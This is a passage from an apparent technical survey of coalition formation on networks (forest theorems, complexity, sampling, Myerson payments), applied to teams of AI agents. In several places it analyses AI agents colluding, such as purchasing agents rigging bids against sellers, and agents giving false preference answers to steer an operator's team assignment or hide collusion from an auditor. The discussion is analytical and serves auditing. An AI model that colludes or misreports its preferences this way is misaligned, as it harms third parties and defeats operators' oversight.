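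The model doesn't include the people affected by the agents' work. A group of purchasing agents that rigs bids may be core stable and Nash stable because every member profits, while the sellers, who are not players in the game, bear the cost.

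## Telling from the network whether a stable grouping exists

Before searching for a core stable or individually stable partition, the analyst can check whether the network has any cycles. If it has none, partitions of both kinds exist whatever the agents' preferences. Otherwise, whether they exist depends on those preferences.

### A ring of three agents

The smallest cycle links three agents to each other. Take Aziz and Savani's example from the first section, in which agent 1's favourite partner is 2, agent 2's is 3 and agent 3's is 1. With the same scores as there, every partition fails:

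| Partition | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | What upsets it |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | −1, −1, −1 | Any agent leaves to be alone |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0, 0, 0 | Any two agents form a pair |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 2, 1, 0 | Agent 2 leaves 1 for 3 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 0, 2, 1 | Agent 3 leaves 2 for 1 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1, 0, 2 | Agent 1 leaves 3 for 2 |

In each of the last three rows, the agent that leaves gains a point, and so does the agent it joins. Both prefer the new pair, so the partition is not core stable. It is not individually stable either, because the new partner consents to the move. This also rules out Nash stability, since every Nash stable partition is individually stable. The agents could keep switching partners forever, with 1 and 2 together, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1, then 1 and 2 again.

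Deleting the link between agents 1 and 3 leaves the line 1–2–3, and the partition {2, 3}, {1} becomes stable. Agent 2 has its favourite partner. Agent 3 would prefer agent 1 but can reach it only through agent 2, and the group of three is worse for everyone. Agent 1 could join the pair, but its utility would fall from 0 to −1. No connected group or single agent can gain by deviating, so the partition is core stable, Nash stable and individually stable.

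Deleting either of the other links also produces a stable partition. In each case, the agent in the middle of the remaining line gets its favourite partner and the third agent is alone, so whoever chooses which link to delete also chooses which agent is left out.

### The forest theorems

A forest is a graph without cycles. It can be a single tree, such as a line or a star, or several trees with no links between them. The central theorem is that a core stable partition exists for every possible set of preferences if and only if the communication graph is a forest. The preferences can be any rankings, including those that cannot be represented by adding up values.

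Igarashi and Elkind credit this theorem to Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992) and to two papers by Gabrielle Demange, from 1994 and 2004. Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Jennings write in *Coalitional Stability in Structured Environments* (2012) that the earlier proofs for trees assumed that two groups never lose by merging. Demange's 2004 paper, *On group stability in hierarchies and networks*, removed that assumption. This matters for AI agents because merging can easily make a team too large to be useful.

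Igarashi and Elkind proved the same equivalence for individual stability. They also proved it for both tests at once, so on a forest some partition is both core stable and individually stable. Their short proof of the combined result starts by changing the agents' preferences. Wherever an agent is indifferent between a coalition and a larger one that contains it, the agent now prefers the larger one. The core theorem still applies, so a core stable partition exists. Suppose that in this partition an agent could gain by joining a team whose members all consent. Under the changed preferences, any member who was indifferent also gains, so the enlarged team would be a connected group in which everyone gains, which contradicts core stability.

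In the previous section's example in which A values C at 0, the partition {A, B}, {C} was core stable but not individually stable. If A and B break their ties in favour of the larger group, the only core stable partition is the team of three, which is also individually stable.

### Why trees work

Demange's proof for the core gives each agent a *guarantee level*, the score it can secure from the part of the tree below it. Pick any agent as the root, so that every other agent has one neighbour above it and possibly some below. Then work upwards from the agents at the bottom:

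1. An agent with nobody below it can only count on being alone, so its guarantee level is its score alone.
2. Any other agent looks at every connected group in which it is the top member. It keeps the groups that give each of the other members at least that member's own guarantee level, and its guarantee level is its score in the best of these. Being alone always qualifies.
3. When every agent has a level, the root forms its best group. Each agent directly below that group then forms its own best group, and so on down the tree.

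In symbols, if $R_i$ contains the connected groups with $i$ at the top, the guarantee level is

$$g_i = \max\{\,U_i(T) : T \in R_i,\ U_j(T) \ge g_j \text{ for every other } j \in T\,\}.$$

In the resulting partition, every agent scores at least its guarantee level. Suppose a connected group $X$ could form in which every member scores strictly higher. Because the network is a tree, $X$ has a single top member, $i$. Every other member would score above its guarantee level in $X$, so $X$ was one of the groups that $i$ considered in step 2. Agent $i$ therefore already scores at least as high as it would in $X$, so no such group exists.

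On the line 1–2–3 with agent 1 as the root, agent 3's guarantee level is 0. Agent 2 can pair with agent 3, which gives agent 3 a point, so agent 2's level is 2. Agent 1 would like to pair with agent 2, but that gives agent 2 only 1 point, less than its guarantee. Agent 1 stays alone, and the result is again {2, 3}, {1}.

The root is chosen only for the calculation, but when several partitions are stable, the choice can affect which one the procedure finds. In the previous section's variant, where A and C are enemies and B likes them equally, the procedure produces {A, B}, {C} with A as the root and {A}, {B, C} with C as the root. Both partitions are core stable. Running the procedure once therefore finds one stable partition but may miss others.

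### Why any cycle can fail

On a ring, guarantee levels become circular. How much agent 1 can expect from agent 2 depends on what 2 can get from 3, which depends on what 3 can get from 1. Each level depends on another, so none can be calculated first.

The three-agent example carries over to any longer cycle. We can divide the cycle into three consecutive stretches, P, Q and R, and make P with Q, Q with R, and R with P the only attractive groups. Members of P prefer to be with Q, those of Q with R, and those of R with P. Everyone ranks all other groups below being alone. Any two of the attractive groups overlap, so a partition can contain at most one of them, and another can always break up the partition.

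Demange (2006), in *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games*, calls three groups a *Condorcet triple* if each pair of them has a member in common but all three do not. The name comes from a voting paradox in which one majority prefers a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. Every cycle contains such a triple. Trees contain none, because three connected groups in a tree that overlap in pairs must all share an agent. If we take one agent from each overlap, the paths between these three agents all pass through a single agent, who must belong to all three groups. For preferences among the groups to form a cycle as in the paradox, that agent would have to prefer each group to the one before it and the first to the last, which no consistent ranking allows.

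Individual stability needs a separate construction, because several adjacent agents can't move together. Igarashi and Elkind let each agent on the cycle care only about having the next agent in its group, as long as the group is within a size limit. For a cycle of four agents, the limit is three. Four agents can't divide into groups of exactly three, so at least one group has room. The agent just before that group on the cycle wants to join it, since its preferred neighbour is there, and the members don't mind. No partition is therefore individually stable. With a suitable size limit, the same construction works on any cycle, including one within a larger network.

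The equivalence depends on every connected group being feasible. On a forest, the guarantee survives if the rules exclude some of these groups, as long as agents can be alone. It therefore holds on a tree under the rule of Bilò and colleagues that one member of a group must have a direct link to every other. On networks with cycles, excluding groups can create a guarantee. For example, if purchasing agents deal only with sales agents, and each contract joins exactly one of each, a stable set of contracts always exists even if the network has many cycles. Demange (2024), in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games*, traces this to the deferred-acceptance procedure of Gale and Shapley (1962) and stresses that having two sides is essential. If any two agents can pair up, a stable outcome is no longer guaranteed.

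Igarashi's *Coalition Formation in Structured Environments* describes a broader condition that covers both trees and two-sided pairs. It rules out Condorcet triples and their larger counterparts, and also restricts how the feasible groups overlap. Finding a Condorcet triple is therefore a quick way to show that a stable grouping isn't guaranteed, but the absence of such triples alone doesn't prove that one is.

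### Networks with cycles that are stable anyway

A network with a cycle has no stable partition under some preferences, but it can have one under others. In the ring of three, suppose agent 3 prefers agent 2 to agent 1. Agents 2 and 3 are then each other's favourites, so the partition {2, 3}, {1} is stable even with all three links in place. If every agent still ranks pairs first, being alone second and the group of three last, the agents can choose their favourites in eight ways. Only the two in which the favourites go round in a circle leave no stable partition.

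A stable grouping always exists when all members of each possible group value it by the same score. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012), a survey, gives the example of agents who are points on a map and prefer nearer partners. A stable pairing always exists there because both members of a pair judge it by the same distance. The argument extends to groups of any size on any network. A stable partition can be built by forming the feasible group with the highest score, setting its members aside, and repeating with the rest. No one in the first group can do better, and members of each later group could do better only with someone from an earlier one, who has no reason to leave. So if an operator gives every member of a team the same team score, and the agents care only about that score, a core stable partition exists even among fully linked agents.

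Preferences can also provide the tree structure when the network of channels has cycles, as in the theorem of Aziz and colleagues mentioned earlier, where agents judge a group by its average value and the links between friends form no cycles. If a group consists of parts with no friendships between them, the members of any part that contains friends would do better on their own, because they would keep the same friends in a smaller group. Only groups connected by friendship matter, so the forest theorem guarantees a core stable partition no matter how many channels there are.

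### Random preferences

For the case where every agent is linked to every other and the analyst knows nothing about their preferences, several studies draw the preferences at random. Whether a stable grouping exists then depends heavily on which test of stability is used.

In *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution*, Chin and Michelen (2026) study an even number of agents who must all form pairs. Each agent ranks the others in a random order, and a pairing is stable if no two agents prefer each other to their partners. They prove that for large enough $n$ the probability that a stable pairing exists is at most $n^{-1/17}$, which confirms a conjecture from 1989. Odd rings are the only obstacle to a stable pairing, and the smallest has three agents.

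This bound falls very slowly and would reach one half only at 131,072 agents. Chin and Michelen also quote a sharper conjecture by Mertens, based on simulations, that the probability is close to $2.17\,n^{-1/4}$ for large $n$. That would be about 69% for 100 agents and 22% for 10,000, so small groups of peers have a fair chance of stability but very large ones do not. For games where groups can be any size, Collins, Etemadidavan and Khallouli (2020), in *Generating Empirical Core Size Distributions of Hedonic Games*, searched millions of random games with up to 13 players and found a significant chance that no core stable partition exists.

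A stable grouping can be more likely to exist when the test considers only moves by single agents. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) studies agents that assign each other random values between −1 and 1 and judge a group by the sum of their values for its other members. As the number of agents grows, the probability that an individually stable partition exists approaches 1, while the probability that a Nash stable one exists approaches 0. The paper's algorithm builds groups of agents that value each other highly, and makes them large enough that at least one member is likely to object to any given newcomer. That objection blocks a move under individual stability but not under Nash stability. For fully linked agents, giving team members a veto over newcomers may therefore do more for stability than redesigning the network.

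AI agents' preferences are probably far from independent, especially if the agents are copies of one model. Suppose they can only form pairs and all rank the possible partners in the same order. The two highest-ranked agents then pair up, followed by the next two, and the result is stable. But if each agent's ranking reflects its own task, their preferences could form a cycle. For example, a coder may want the tester who catches the most bugs, the tester may want a reviewer who approves quickly, and the reviewer may want a coder whose work needs little checking.

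### Reading common layouts

A connected network of $n$ agents has no cycles exactly when it has $n-1$ links, so the analyst can often apply the theorem by counting:

| Ten agents | Links | Links to cut to reach a tree | Core and individual stability guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Orchestrator and nine workers | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Orchestrator, leads and workers | 9 | 0 | Yes |
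| Ring | 10 | 1 | No |
| Two orchestrators sharing eight workers | 16 | 7 | No |
| All linked, or a shared board | 45 | 36 | No |

The software project from the first section is a chain, so it has a partition that is both core stable and individually stable, whatever the five agents want. An orchestrator with layers of subagents also has one, provided each subagent deals only with the agent above it and those below it. Demange's 2004 paper suggests this stability is one reason hierarchies are so common, since only a limited set of subgroups has the power to break away. This explanation applies only loosely to AI systems, because developers usually choose an orchestrator for being simple to control.

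Adding one link can remove the guarantee that a stable grouping exists. If an orchestrator's two workers can message each other, as named subagents in Claude Code can, the three form a triangle, the same network as the ring of three. Two orchestrators that share the same workers also create cycles. Demange (2006) describes a similar case with firms and workers, which translates directly to orchestrators and workers. Suppose orchestrator 1 and worker a want a third member and prefer worker b to worker c. Worker b would rather join orchestrator 2 and c, while c would rather join orchestrator 1 and a. If everyone would rather be alone than in any other group, no grouping is stable. Worker b leaves orchestrator 1 and a to join orchestrator 2 and c, then c leaves to join orchestrator 1 and a, who then replace c with b.

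If a network spans several companies and each company's agents are fully linked to each other, the network has many cycles, so a stable grouping is not guaranteed. But if all of a company's agents always act together for the company, the analyst can treat the company as one player and look only at the links between companies. The network of a buyer and several suppliers who don't deal with each other is then a star, so a stable grouping is guaranteed. This no longer holds if agents inside one company can team up with outsiders against their employer's interest, which is the case an auditor would worry about.

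### What a forest does not guarantee

The theorems cover only core stability and individual stability. The A–B–C example in the previous section is a line with no Nash stable partition, and the strict core can also be empty on a line.

Even the milder version of in-neighbour stability can fail there. Igarashi and Elkind show this with five parties in a line from far left to far right. The centre likes both moderate parties and dislikes both extreme ones. The moderates don't mind the centre or the extreme party on their own side, and each extreme party wants to be with the centre. When the centre pairs with the moderate left, the moderate left lets in the far left. The centre is then no better off than alone, so it moves to the moderate right, which lets in the far right. No partition is stable against these moves. Even a simple chain of agents may therefore never settle if contacts decide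 on new members.

The theorems also assume that groups do not affect each other. Chalkiadakis and colleagues drop this assumption for groups whose members can share what they earn. They prove that a stable outcome still exists on every tree if a departing group expects the others to regroup in the way that harms it most. If it expects the most favourable regrouping, even a line of four agents may have no stable outcome. In one example, two agents at one end earn 10 together if the other two also work together, and 11 if the other two split up. But the other two earn 10 as a pair and only 8 in total if they split, so they have reason to get back together.

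According to *On the Stability of Hierarchies in Games with Externalities*, the guarantee for trees still holds when groups harm each other, but not necessarily when they benefit each other. Teams of agents that compete for the same contracts are closer to the harmful case, and teams that publish tools anyone can use are closer to the beneficial one.

### What it costs to cut links

An operator could guarantee a stable partition by cutting links until no cycles are left. Demange (2006) points out that removing possible groups leaves fewer that can break up a partition, but also fewer that can form. The stable outcomes after the cut may therefore be quite different from those before it.

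Suppose agents a and b value each other at 1, c and d value each other at 1, and all other values are −1. If everyone is linked, the two pairs form, every agent scores 1, and the partition passes all the tests in the previous section. If the operator cuts the network down to a star around a, c and d can no longer work as a pair and end up alone, so the total score falls from 4 to 2. The operator has given up half the value to guarantee a stable grouping, which these agents already had. A chain a–b–c–d would have kept both pairs.

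For any partition of a connected network, some tree keeps all its groups connected. The operator can keep just enough links to connect the members of each group, then just enough to join the groups, and cut the rest. If the partition was stable before the cut, it stays stable, because the remaining groups and moves were all possible before. This requires knowing a good partition in advance, and an operator who knows one may be able to assign the teams directly. Cutting links without knowing one is riskier, especially since a fully linked network of ten agents has to lose 36 of its 45 links to become a tree. Every link in a tree is also the only route between the agents on either side of it, so the network splits if any link fails.

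It also matters whether the operator wants the groups to last. In the ring of three, no pair can last, because one of its members always has a better offer. If the pairs form to rig bids, this instability protects the sellers. Deleting the link between 1 and 3 would end the constant regrouping, but it would also make the cartel of 2 and 3 stable.

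## Computing a stable grouping

Every network without cycles (a forest) has an individually stable partition. Igarashi and Elkind give an algorithm that finds one while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible partitions, which number more than 500 million for thirty agents on a tree.

### Working up a tree

The algorithm picks a root and starts from the agents at the bottom, as Demange's method does. Each agent in turn gets a provisional group, which contains only that agent and others below it:

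1. An agent with nobody below it starts alone.
2. Any other agent looks at the provisional groups of the agents directly below it. It keeps those whose members would all be at least as well off if it joined, then picks whichever it likes best among these and being alone.
3. The new group then grows. An agent directly below one of its members joins if it would be strictly better off than in its own provisional group and no member would lose. This continues until nobody else can join.
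4. Once the root has its group, that group is final. Each agent directly below it keeps its own provisional group, and so on down the tree.

An agent that joins in step 3 joins alone. The other members of its provisional group return to the provisional groups they had before joining that one.

Take the line A–B–C from the section on stability tests, where A gains 1 from B's company but loses 2 from C's. With B as the root, the run is short:

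- A and C have nobody below them, so each starts alone with a score of 0.
- B could join either. A would go from 0 to 1 and C from 0 to 2, so both accept. B would score 2 with A and 0 with C or alone, so it picks A.
- C now wants to join the pair, which would raise its score from 0 to 2. B scores 2 either way, but A would fall from 1 to −1, so A refuses.

The result is {A, B}, {C}, the only individually stable partition in this game. With A as the root, the algorithm takes more steps to reach it. B and C first form a provisional pair, since C gains 2 and B loses nothing. A would score −1 if it joined them, so it stays alone. Then B leaves C for A, because B gains 2 and A gains 1. C tries to join them, but A refuses.

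The method works because each agent ends up at least as well off as in the provisional group it got when the algorithm reached it. Its score can fall along the way, as C's did from 2 to 0 when B left C for A, but never below its score in that group. On a tree, two neighbouring groups touch at a single link, and only the two agents at its ends could move between them. The upper agent has no reason to move down to a lower group that would accept it, because it had that option in step 2 and ended up with something at least as good. If the lower agent wanted to move up and the upper group accepted it, step 3 would already have let it in.

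Igarashi and Elkind measure the algorithm's work by counting preference queries, such as "does this agent prefer this group to that one?" It needs at most on the order of $n^4$ queries, because a group can grow up to $n$ times, up to $n$ agents may want to join each time, each of those agents requires up to $n$ queries, and the algorithm repeats this for all $n$ agents. That is 10,000 queries for ten agents and 810,000 for thirty. Many networks need far fewer. In a star of ten agents with the hub as the root, only the hub has anyone below it, so the total stays under 230.

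The algorithm is fast because it adds one agent at a time, but this also means it can miss a group that has to form all at once. In the earlier variant where A and C put up with B only to reach each other, the algorithm leaves each agent on its own, although all three would gain by forming one group.

### Why the core is harder

Demange's method finds a core stable partition by having each agent compare every connected group in which it is the top member. Igarashi and Elkind note that its running time is polynomial in the number of connected coalitions, a number that depends heavily on the network's shape. Thirty agents in a line have 465 connected coalitions, but thirty in a star have 536,870,941. A star of twenty has only about half a million, which a computer can handle easily if it has a formula for the scores, while a star of fifty has over 500 trillion.

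A cleverer method probably can't avoid this. Igarashi and Elkind show that finding a core stable partition on a star is as hard as the clique problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a graph that are all linked to each other. Their argument uses the enemy-oriented preferences from the first section, under which a friend is worth 1 and no number of friends makes up for an enemy. Suppose an orchestrator is friends with every worker, and any two workers are either friends or enemies.

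No worker will stay in a group with an enemy, so the orchestrator can only keep a set of workers who are all friends with each other. If there are $k$ of them, everyone in the group scores $k$. Suppose the workers include a larger set of $m$ mutual friends. The orchestrator and those $m$ workers could form a group in which each scores $m$. All of them would gain, because the orchestrator had scored $k$ and each worker had scored either $k$ or 0. The partition is therefore core stable only if the orchestrator has the largest set of mutual friends among the workers.

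Suppose that among five workers, a, b and c are all friends, d and e are friends, and all other pairs are enemies. If the orchestrator is grouped with d and e, each of the three scores 2. No single worker can join them, so the partition is individually stable, and the tree algorithm may well stop there. But the orchestrator could form a group with a, b and c, in which everyone would score 3. Individual stability requires only a set of workers that nobody else can join, while core stability requires the largest such set, and finding it may mean comparing sets that have no workers in common.

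The clique problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Checking a proposed answer is no easier here, because confirming that the orchestrator's group is core stable means proving that no larger compatible set exists. A strictly core stable partition exists in this game only if the largest set is unique. If two sets tie for largest, the workers who are only in the second can draw the orchestrator away from the first without making it worse off.

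However, NP-hardness describes the worst case. The largest compatible set may be easy to find even among hundreds of workers if few of them conflict or if they fall into a few types.

### What is fast on which network

The main results of the 2016 paper compare lines with general trees. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of agents.

| Test | Line | Trees in general |
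|---|---|---|
| Individual stability | Fast | Fast |
| Core stability | Fast | NP-hard, even on a star |
| Nash stability | Fast | NP-hard, even on a star |
| In-neighbour stability | Fast | NP-hard |

The hard cases remain hard even when agents add up their values for the other members. For Nash and in-neighbour stability, the problem includes deciding whether a stable partition exists, since a network that is a forest may not have one.

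Igarashi and Elkind give an algorithm for Nash stability on forests that runs in time on the order of $n^2s^2$, where $s$ is the number of connected coalitions. The factor is $s^2$ because the algorithm must compare pairs of neighbouring coalitions to rule out moves across the link between them. The bound is about 195 million steps for thirty agents in a line, which is manageable, but more than $10^{20}$ for thirty agents in a star.

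An individually stable partition is easy to compute on trees but not on every network. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs*, by Fanelli, Gourvès and colleagues, cites a result of Gairing and Savani (2010) for agents who are all linked to each other and have symmetric values. Such a partition always exists in this case, and the agents would eventually reach one through their own moves, but finding one is as hard as a class of problems in which step-by-step improvement can take exponentially long.

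When agents have simple preferences, a stable grouping can be easy to compute even on a network with cycles. In the game studied by Bilò and colleagues, every agent wants to be in the largest group in which one member has a direct link to all the others. A greedy procedure puts the agent with the most links in a group with all its neighbours, removes that group from the network and repeats. The paper proves that this always gives a core stable partition, and that the procedure can produce every core stable partition if ties are broken the right way.

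The way the procedure breaks ties can greatly change the grouping it finds. The ten-agent hierarchy from the section on networks has an orchestrator, three leads and two workers under each lead. The orchestrator and the leads have three links each, so the procedure can start with any of them. If it starts with the orchestrator, the orchestrator and the three leads form a group, and all six workers end up alone. If it starts with a lead, that lead forms a group with the orchestrator and the lead's two workers, each of the other leads forms a group with its own two workers, and nobody is alone. Both partitions are core stable, so a forecast based on a single run could depend on how the program happens to break ties. Choosing well among stable partitions is harder. Bilò and colleagues prove that finding the Nash stable partition with the fewest agents left alone is NP-hard.

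Tasks that only one team can take also make the search harder. *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* (Igarashi, Peters and Elkind, 2016) studies a model in which each connected group chooses an activity, and agents care about the activity and the size of their group. If several groups can choose the same activity, finding a stable outcome is fast on any network without cycles. If each activity is open to only one group, deciding whether a Nash stable outcome exists is NP-hard even on a line. For AI agents, the first case is a type of work that many teams can do in parallel, and the second is a single job that one team claims. A claimed job also violates the hedonic assumption, because one team's choice takes an option away from the others.

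A Nash stable grouping is easier to compute when there are few activities. *On Parameterized Complexity of Group Activity Selection Problems on Social Networks* (Igarashi and Bredereck, 2017) gives a method for networks without cycles whose running time grows steeply with the number of activities but not with the number of agents. According to a longer version of the 2016 paper, having few activities doesn't help with the core, which stays hard even on a star with two activities.

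When every agent can reach every other, finding a core stable partition is even harder. *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (Hanaka and Lampis, 2024) studies this case using a graph whose links show how much agents value each other. Deciding whether a core stable partition exists involves searching through partitions and, for each one, searching for a group that would break it up. This second search is hard even when the graph is little more than a star with a second hub.

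The proof for two hubs shows how a few agents can make a simple-looking network hard to analyse. Two central agents, x and y, like each other but start out with other partners. Each remaining agent has a number, roughly what it adds to x's score and takes away from y's. The values are set so that x will join a new group only if its members' numbers add up to at least half the total, and y only if they add up to at most half. A group that breaks up the partition therefore exists only if some of the numbers add up to exactly half, and finding such a set is a classic NP-hard problem when the numbers are large. With a single hub, the graph is a tree and the check is fast.

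Sparse preferences help too. Checking a partition for core stability becomes manageable if each agent cares about only a few others and the graph of values is close to a tree. *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* (2019) describes a result by Peters that finding a Nash stable partition is manageable under the same conditions. In Aziz and colleagues' games where agents average their values, the core is easy to find if the links between friends form a forest, although Demange's method would be slow on the same graph.

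An auditor may be able to consider only groups up to a certain size. Thirty fully linked agents can form over a billion groups, but only 31,930 with four members or fewer. For any fixed limit, checking a given partition against these groups is fast. However, Hanaka and Lampis show that deciding whether any partition withstands them remains NP-hard, even for groups of up to three. A size limit makes sense if larger conspiracies would be hard to coordinate or easy to spot, but it gives no protection against a larger group that manages to conspire anyway.

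### When the agents must be asked

All these running times assume that the answer to a preference query is available and correct. If an operator pays agents by a known formula and the agents care only about that pay, a program can calculate the answers. Otherwise someone has to describe two groups to a language model, ask it to choose between them, and pay for the reply. The description has to cover the task, the other members and the agent's assigned goals, and any of these details could change the answer.

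Guo and colleagues avoid most of this by estimating each model's abilities from benchmarks and deriving a value per member for each group. This requires one round of tests per model instead of a question for every comparison. But the result is a prediction of what agents would want if they cared about the group's measured performance, and agents with other aims may choose differently.

Sampling can also reduce the number of questions. Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick (2018), in *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions*, draw groups at random, ask the members how they rank them, and run a version of Demange's method on those groups alone. On a forest of $n$ agents, a sample of

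$$m = \left\lceil \frac{n}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{n}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

groups is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is a partition that a new group from the same source would break up with probability below $\varepsilon$. For thirty agents, with both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, this takes 3,839 groups, compared with more than 500 million connected groups on a star.

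This guarantee is weaker than core stability in a way that matters for an audit. It covers groups that turn up by chance, but agents that want to collude will look for the one group that suits them, even if it rarely appears in the sample. The guarantee also fails if the network has a cycle. The paper constructs two games on a ring with identical data for the three groups in the sample. In one game, a partition satisfies the guarantee only if some agent is alone, while in the other the whole ring must form a single group, so no method can use the sample to determine which partition to choose.

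Wrong answers are another problem. If an algorithm relies on 200 answers and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them are right only about 13% of the time. Repeating each question reduces random errors, but it can't fix circular preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that noise around a single ranking doesn't explain such preferences. The proof of the tree algorithm depends on consistent rankings. In the proof, an agent likes its final group at least as much as its provisional one, and its provisional one at least as much as the move it passed up, so it doesn't want to make that move. An agent with circular preferences may want to make it anyway.

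The analyst can save effort by asking each question once during the search and repeating questions only to check the result. Suppose the search on a ten-agent star puts the hub in a group with four workers and leaves the other five workers each alone. Testing every single move then takes at most 45 questions: 30 about workers who might join, 5 about members who might leave to be alone, and 10 about the hub pairing with an outsider. Each question should present the two groups in both orders, since position alone decided 42% of choices between equally good options in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). If an agent's answer changes with the order, it is safer to treat the two groups as tied and check whether the partition is stable whichever way the tie is broken.

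An agent can also gain by giving a false answer. Suppose A, B and C are again in a line with B as the root, with these scores and 0 for being alone:

| Coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 3 | – |
| B and C | – | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If everyone answers truthfully, B pairs with A. C wants to join, but B refuses because its score would fall from 3 to 2. If A falsely says it would rather be alone than paired with B, B pairs with C instead. A then asks to join them, and both accept, so A ends up with 3 points instead of 1.

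Testing the result for stability would not expose the lie, because the group of three is individually stable, Nash stable and core stable under the agents' true preferences. The false answer changed which stable partition the algorithm found. An operator who uses such an algorithm to assign teams gives agents a reason to misstate their preferences, at least if they can work out how it uses their answers. Asking agents for their preferences is even less reliable for an auditor, because agents that plan to collude have good reason to deny that they would rather work together.

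### When to try every partition

With few agents, none of these algorithms is necessary. A program can list every partition and test each one against every feasible coalition and every move by a single agent. On a tree, it can list the partitions by trying every choice of links to cut. On a network with cycles, it can go through every set of links that contains no cycle and drop duplicate partitions, since *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (2014) shows that every partition into connected groups comes from such a set.

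The scores are often harder to get than the partitions are to test. Each agent has to give a score to every feasible coalition it could belong to:

| Network | Scores needed | Partitions | Tests of a partition against a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 5 | 35 | 16 | 240 |
| Line of 10 | 220 | 512 | 28,160 |
| Star of 10 | 2,825 | 512 | 266,752 |
| 10 agents, all linked | 5,120 | 115,975 | 118,642,425 |

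An analyst could work through the first row, the software project, in a spreadsheet, and a computer can handle even the last row in minutes. Checking every partition finds all the stable ones under each test, or shows that there are none. It also removes one opportunity for manipulation, because the result no longer depends on a root or on the order in which agents join, though an agent can still lie about its scores.

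If a formula supplies the scores, the analyst can reasonably try every partition for up to about ten fully linked agents, or about twenty in a line. Fifteen fully linked agents already have 1.4 billion partitions. If the scores come from querying language models, the limit depends on the network's shape. A line of twenty agents needs 1,540 scores, which is feasible, but a star of twenty, such as an orchestrator with nineteen workers, needs 5.5 million. For a star that large, the analyst can still use the tree algorithm to find an individually stable partition, then take the few workers most likely to leave and check which of them might leave together.

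## Using payments to hold a group together

If agents can pay each other, a team can keep a valuable member by giving it a larger share. In Airiau's example from the first section, where A and B earn 90, A and C 80, B and C 70, and all three 120, an equal split fails. But if everyone can reach everyone and an agent alone earns nothing, the team stays together under only one split, which gives A 50, B 40 and C 30. Each pair then receives exactly what it could earn on its own, so no pair can gain by leaving.

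### What an unconnected group earns

Myerson brought the network into such games by changing what each set of agents can earn. In his *graph-restricted game*, a set that is not connected earns only the sum of what its connected parts earn. In the notation of Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2005), in *The Component Fairness Solution for Cycle-free Graph Games*, with $L$ for the links,

$$v^L(S) = \sum_{T} v(T),$$

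where $T$ runs over the connected parts of $S$. If A, B and C are in a line, A–B–C, then A and C earn nothing without B instead of 80. On the software project, the planner, tester and reviewer earn what the planner earns alone plus what the tester and reviewer earn as a pair, because the second coder is missing.

### The core with payments

Write $x_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff. A partition, together with a division of what each coalition earns, is in the core if

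$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \quad \text{for every feasible coalition } S.$$

If the members of a feasible coalition together received less than the coalition could earn, they could form it and divide the difference so that each gained. Only the group's total matters, because the other members can compensate anyone who would lose.

Removing the link between A and C in Airiau's example removes the requirement that they get at least 80 between them. A and B must still get at least 90, and B and C at least 70. B's payoff can now be anything from 40 to 120, where before it had to be exactly 40.

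### Three agents and a job for two

Suppose a job pays 1 and any two linked agents can do it. A third agent adds nothing, so all three together also earn 1, and an agent alone earns 0. If all three are linked, the core requires

$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \qquad x_B + x_C \ge 1, \qquad x_A + x_C \ge 1.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $2(x_A + x_B + x_C) \ge 3$, so the agents need at least 1.5 in total. No partition earns more than 1, so the core is empty. If the agents split the 1 equally, any two can leave and get 0.5 each. If A and B get 0.5 each, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4.

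On the line A–B–C, the requirement for A and C disappears. Since A and B must get at least 1 and the total is 1, nothing is left for C. In the same way, B and C must get at least 1, which leaves nothing for A. So B gets everything, and this division passes every test:

| Coalition | Could earn | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
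| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

B's payoff comes from both holding the only route between the others and needing only one of them. If A asks for 0.1, B can deal with C instead, since C gains from any offer above 0. In the glove example from the first section, the middle player also holds the only route, but a sale requires all three players, so every division of the price is in the core, even one that gives the middle player nothing. A gateway agent in front of several interchangeable workers is therefore in a much stronger position than one that connects two specialists. Linking A and C directly would end B's advantage, but no division would then be stable.

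### Fair shares and stable shares

On this line, the Myerson value gives B 2/3 and A and C 1/6 each. It is fair in Myerson's sense because deleting a link reduces the payments to the two agents it connects by the same amount. Without the link between A and B, for instance, A would fall from 1/6 to 0 and B from 2/3 to 1/2. But A and B together receive only 5/6, so they could do better by leaving C out.

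Whether A and B leave the team of three depends on whether they can bargain. If a platform divides every team's earnings by the Myerson value and allows no side payments, B gets 2/3 in the team of three and 1/2 in a pair, so it stays. If A can promise B 0.8 of the pair's earnings, both gain by leaving. Parilina and Sedakov (2014), in *Stable cooperation in graph-restricted games*, study partitions under fixed payment rules like the Myerson value, using a test similar to Nash stability.

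Herings and colleagues propose a different rule for networks without cycles. It makes each agent the root in turn, pays every agent what it adds to the agents below it, and averages the results. Applied to Airiau's numbers on the line, it works out as follows:

| Root | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Average | 16.7 | 93.3 | 10 |

The average is always in the core if separate groups never lose by merging. When a link is deleted, the agents on each side lose the same amount on average. In the job for two, however, the average also gives B everything, because that is the only division in the core.

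### When the agents form several teams

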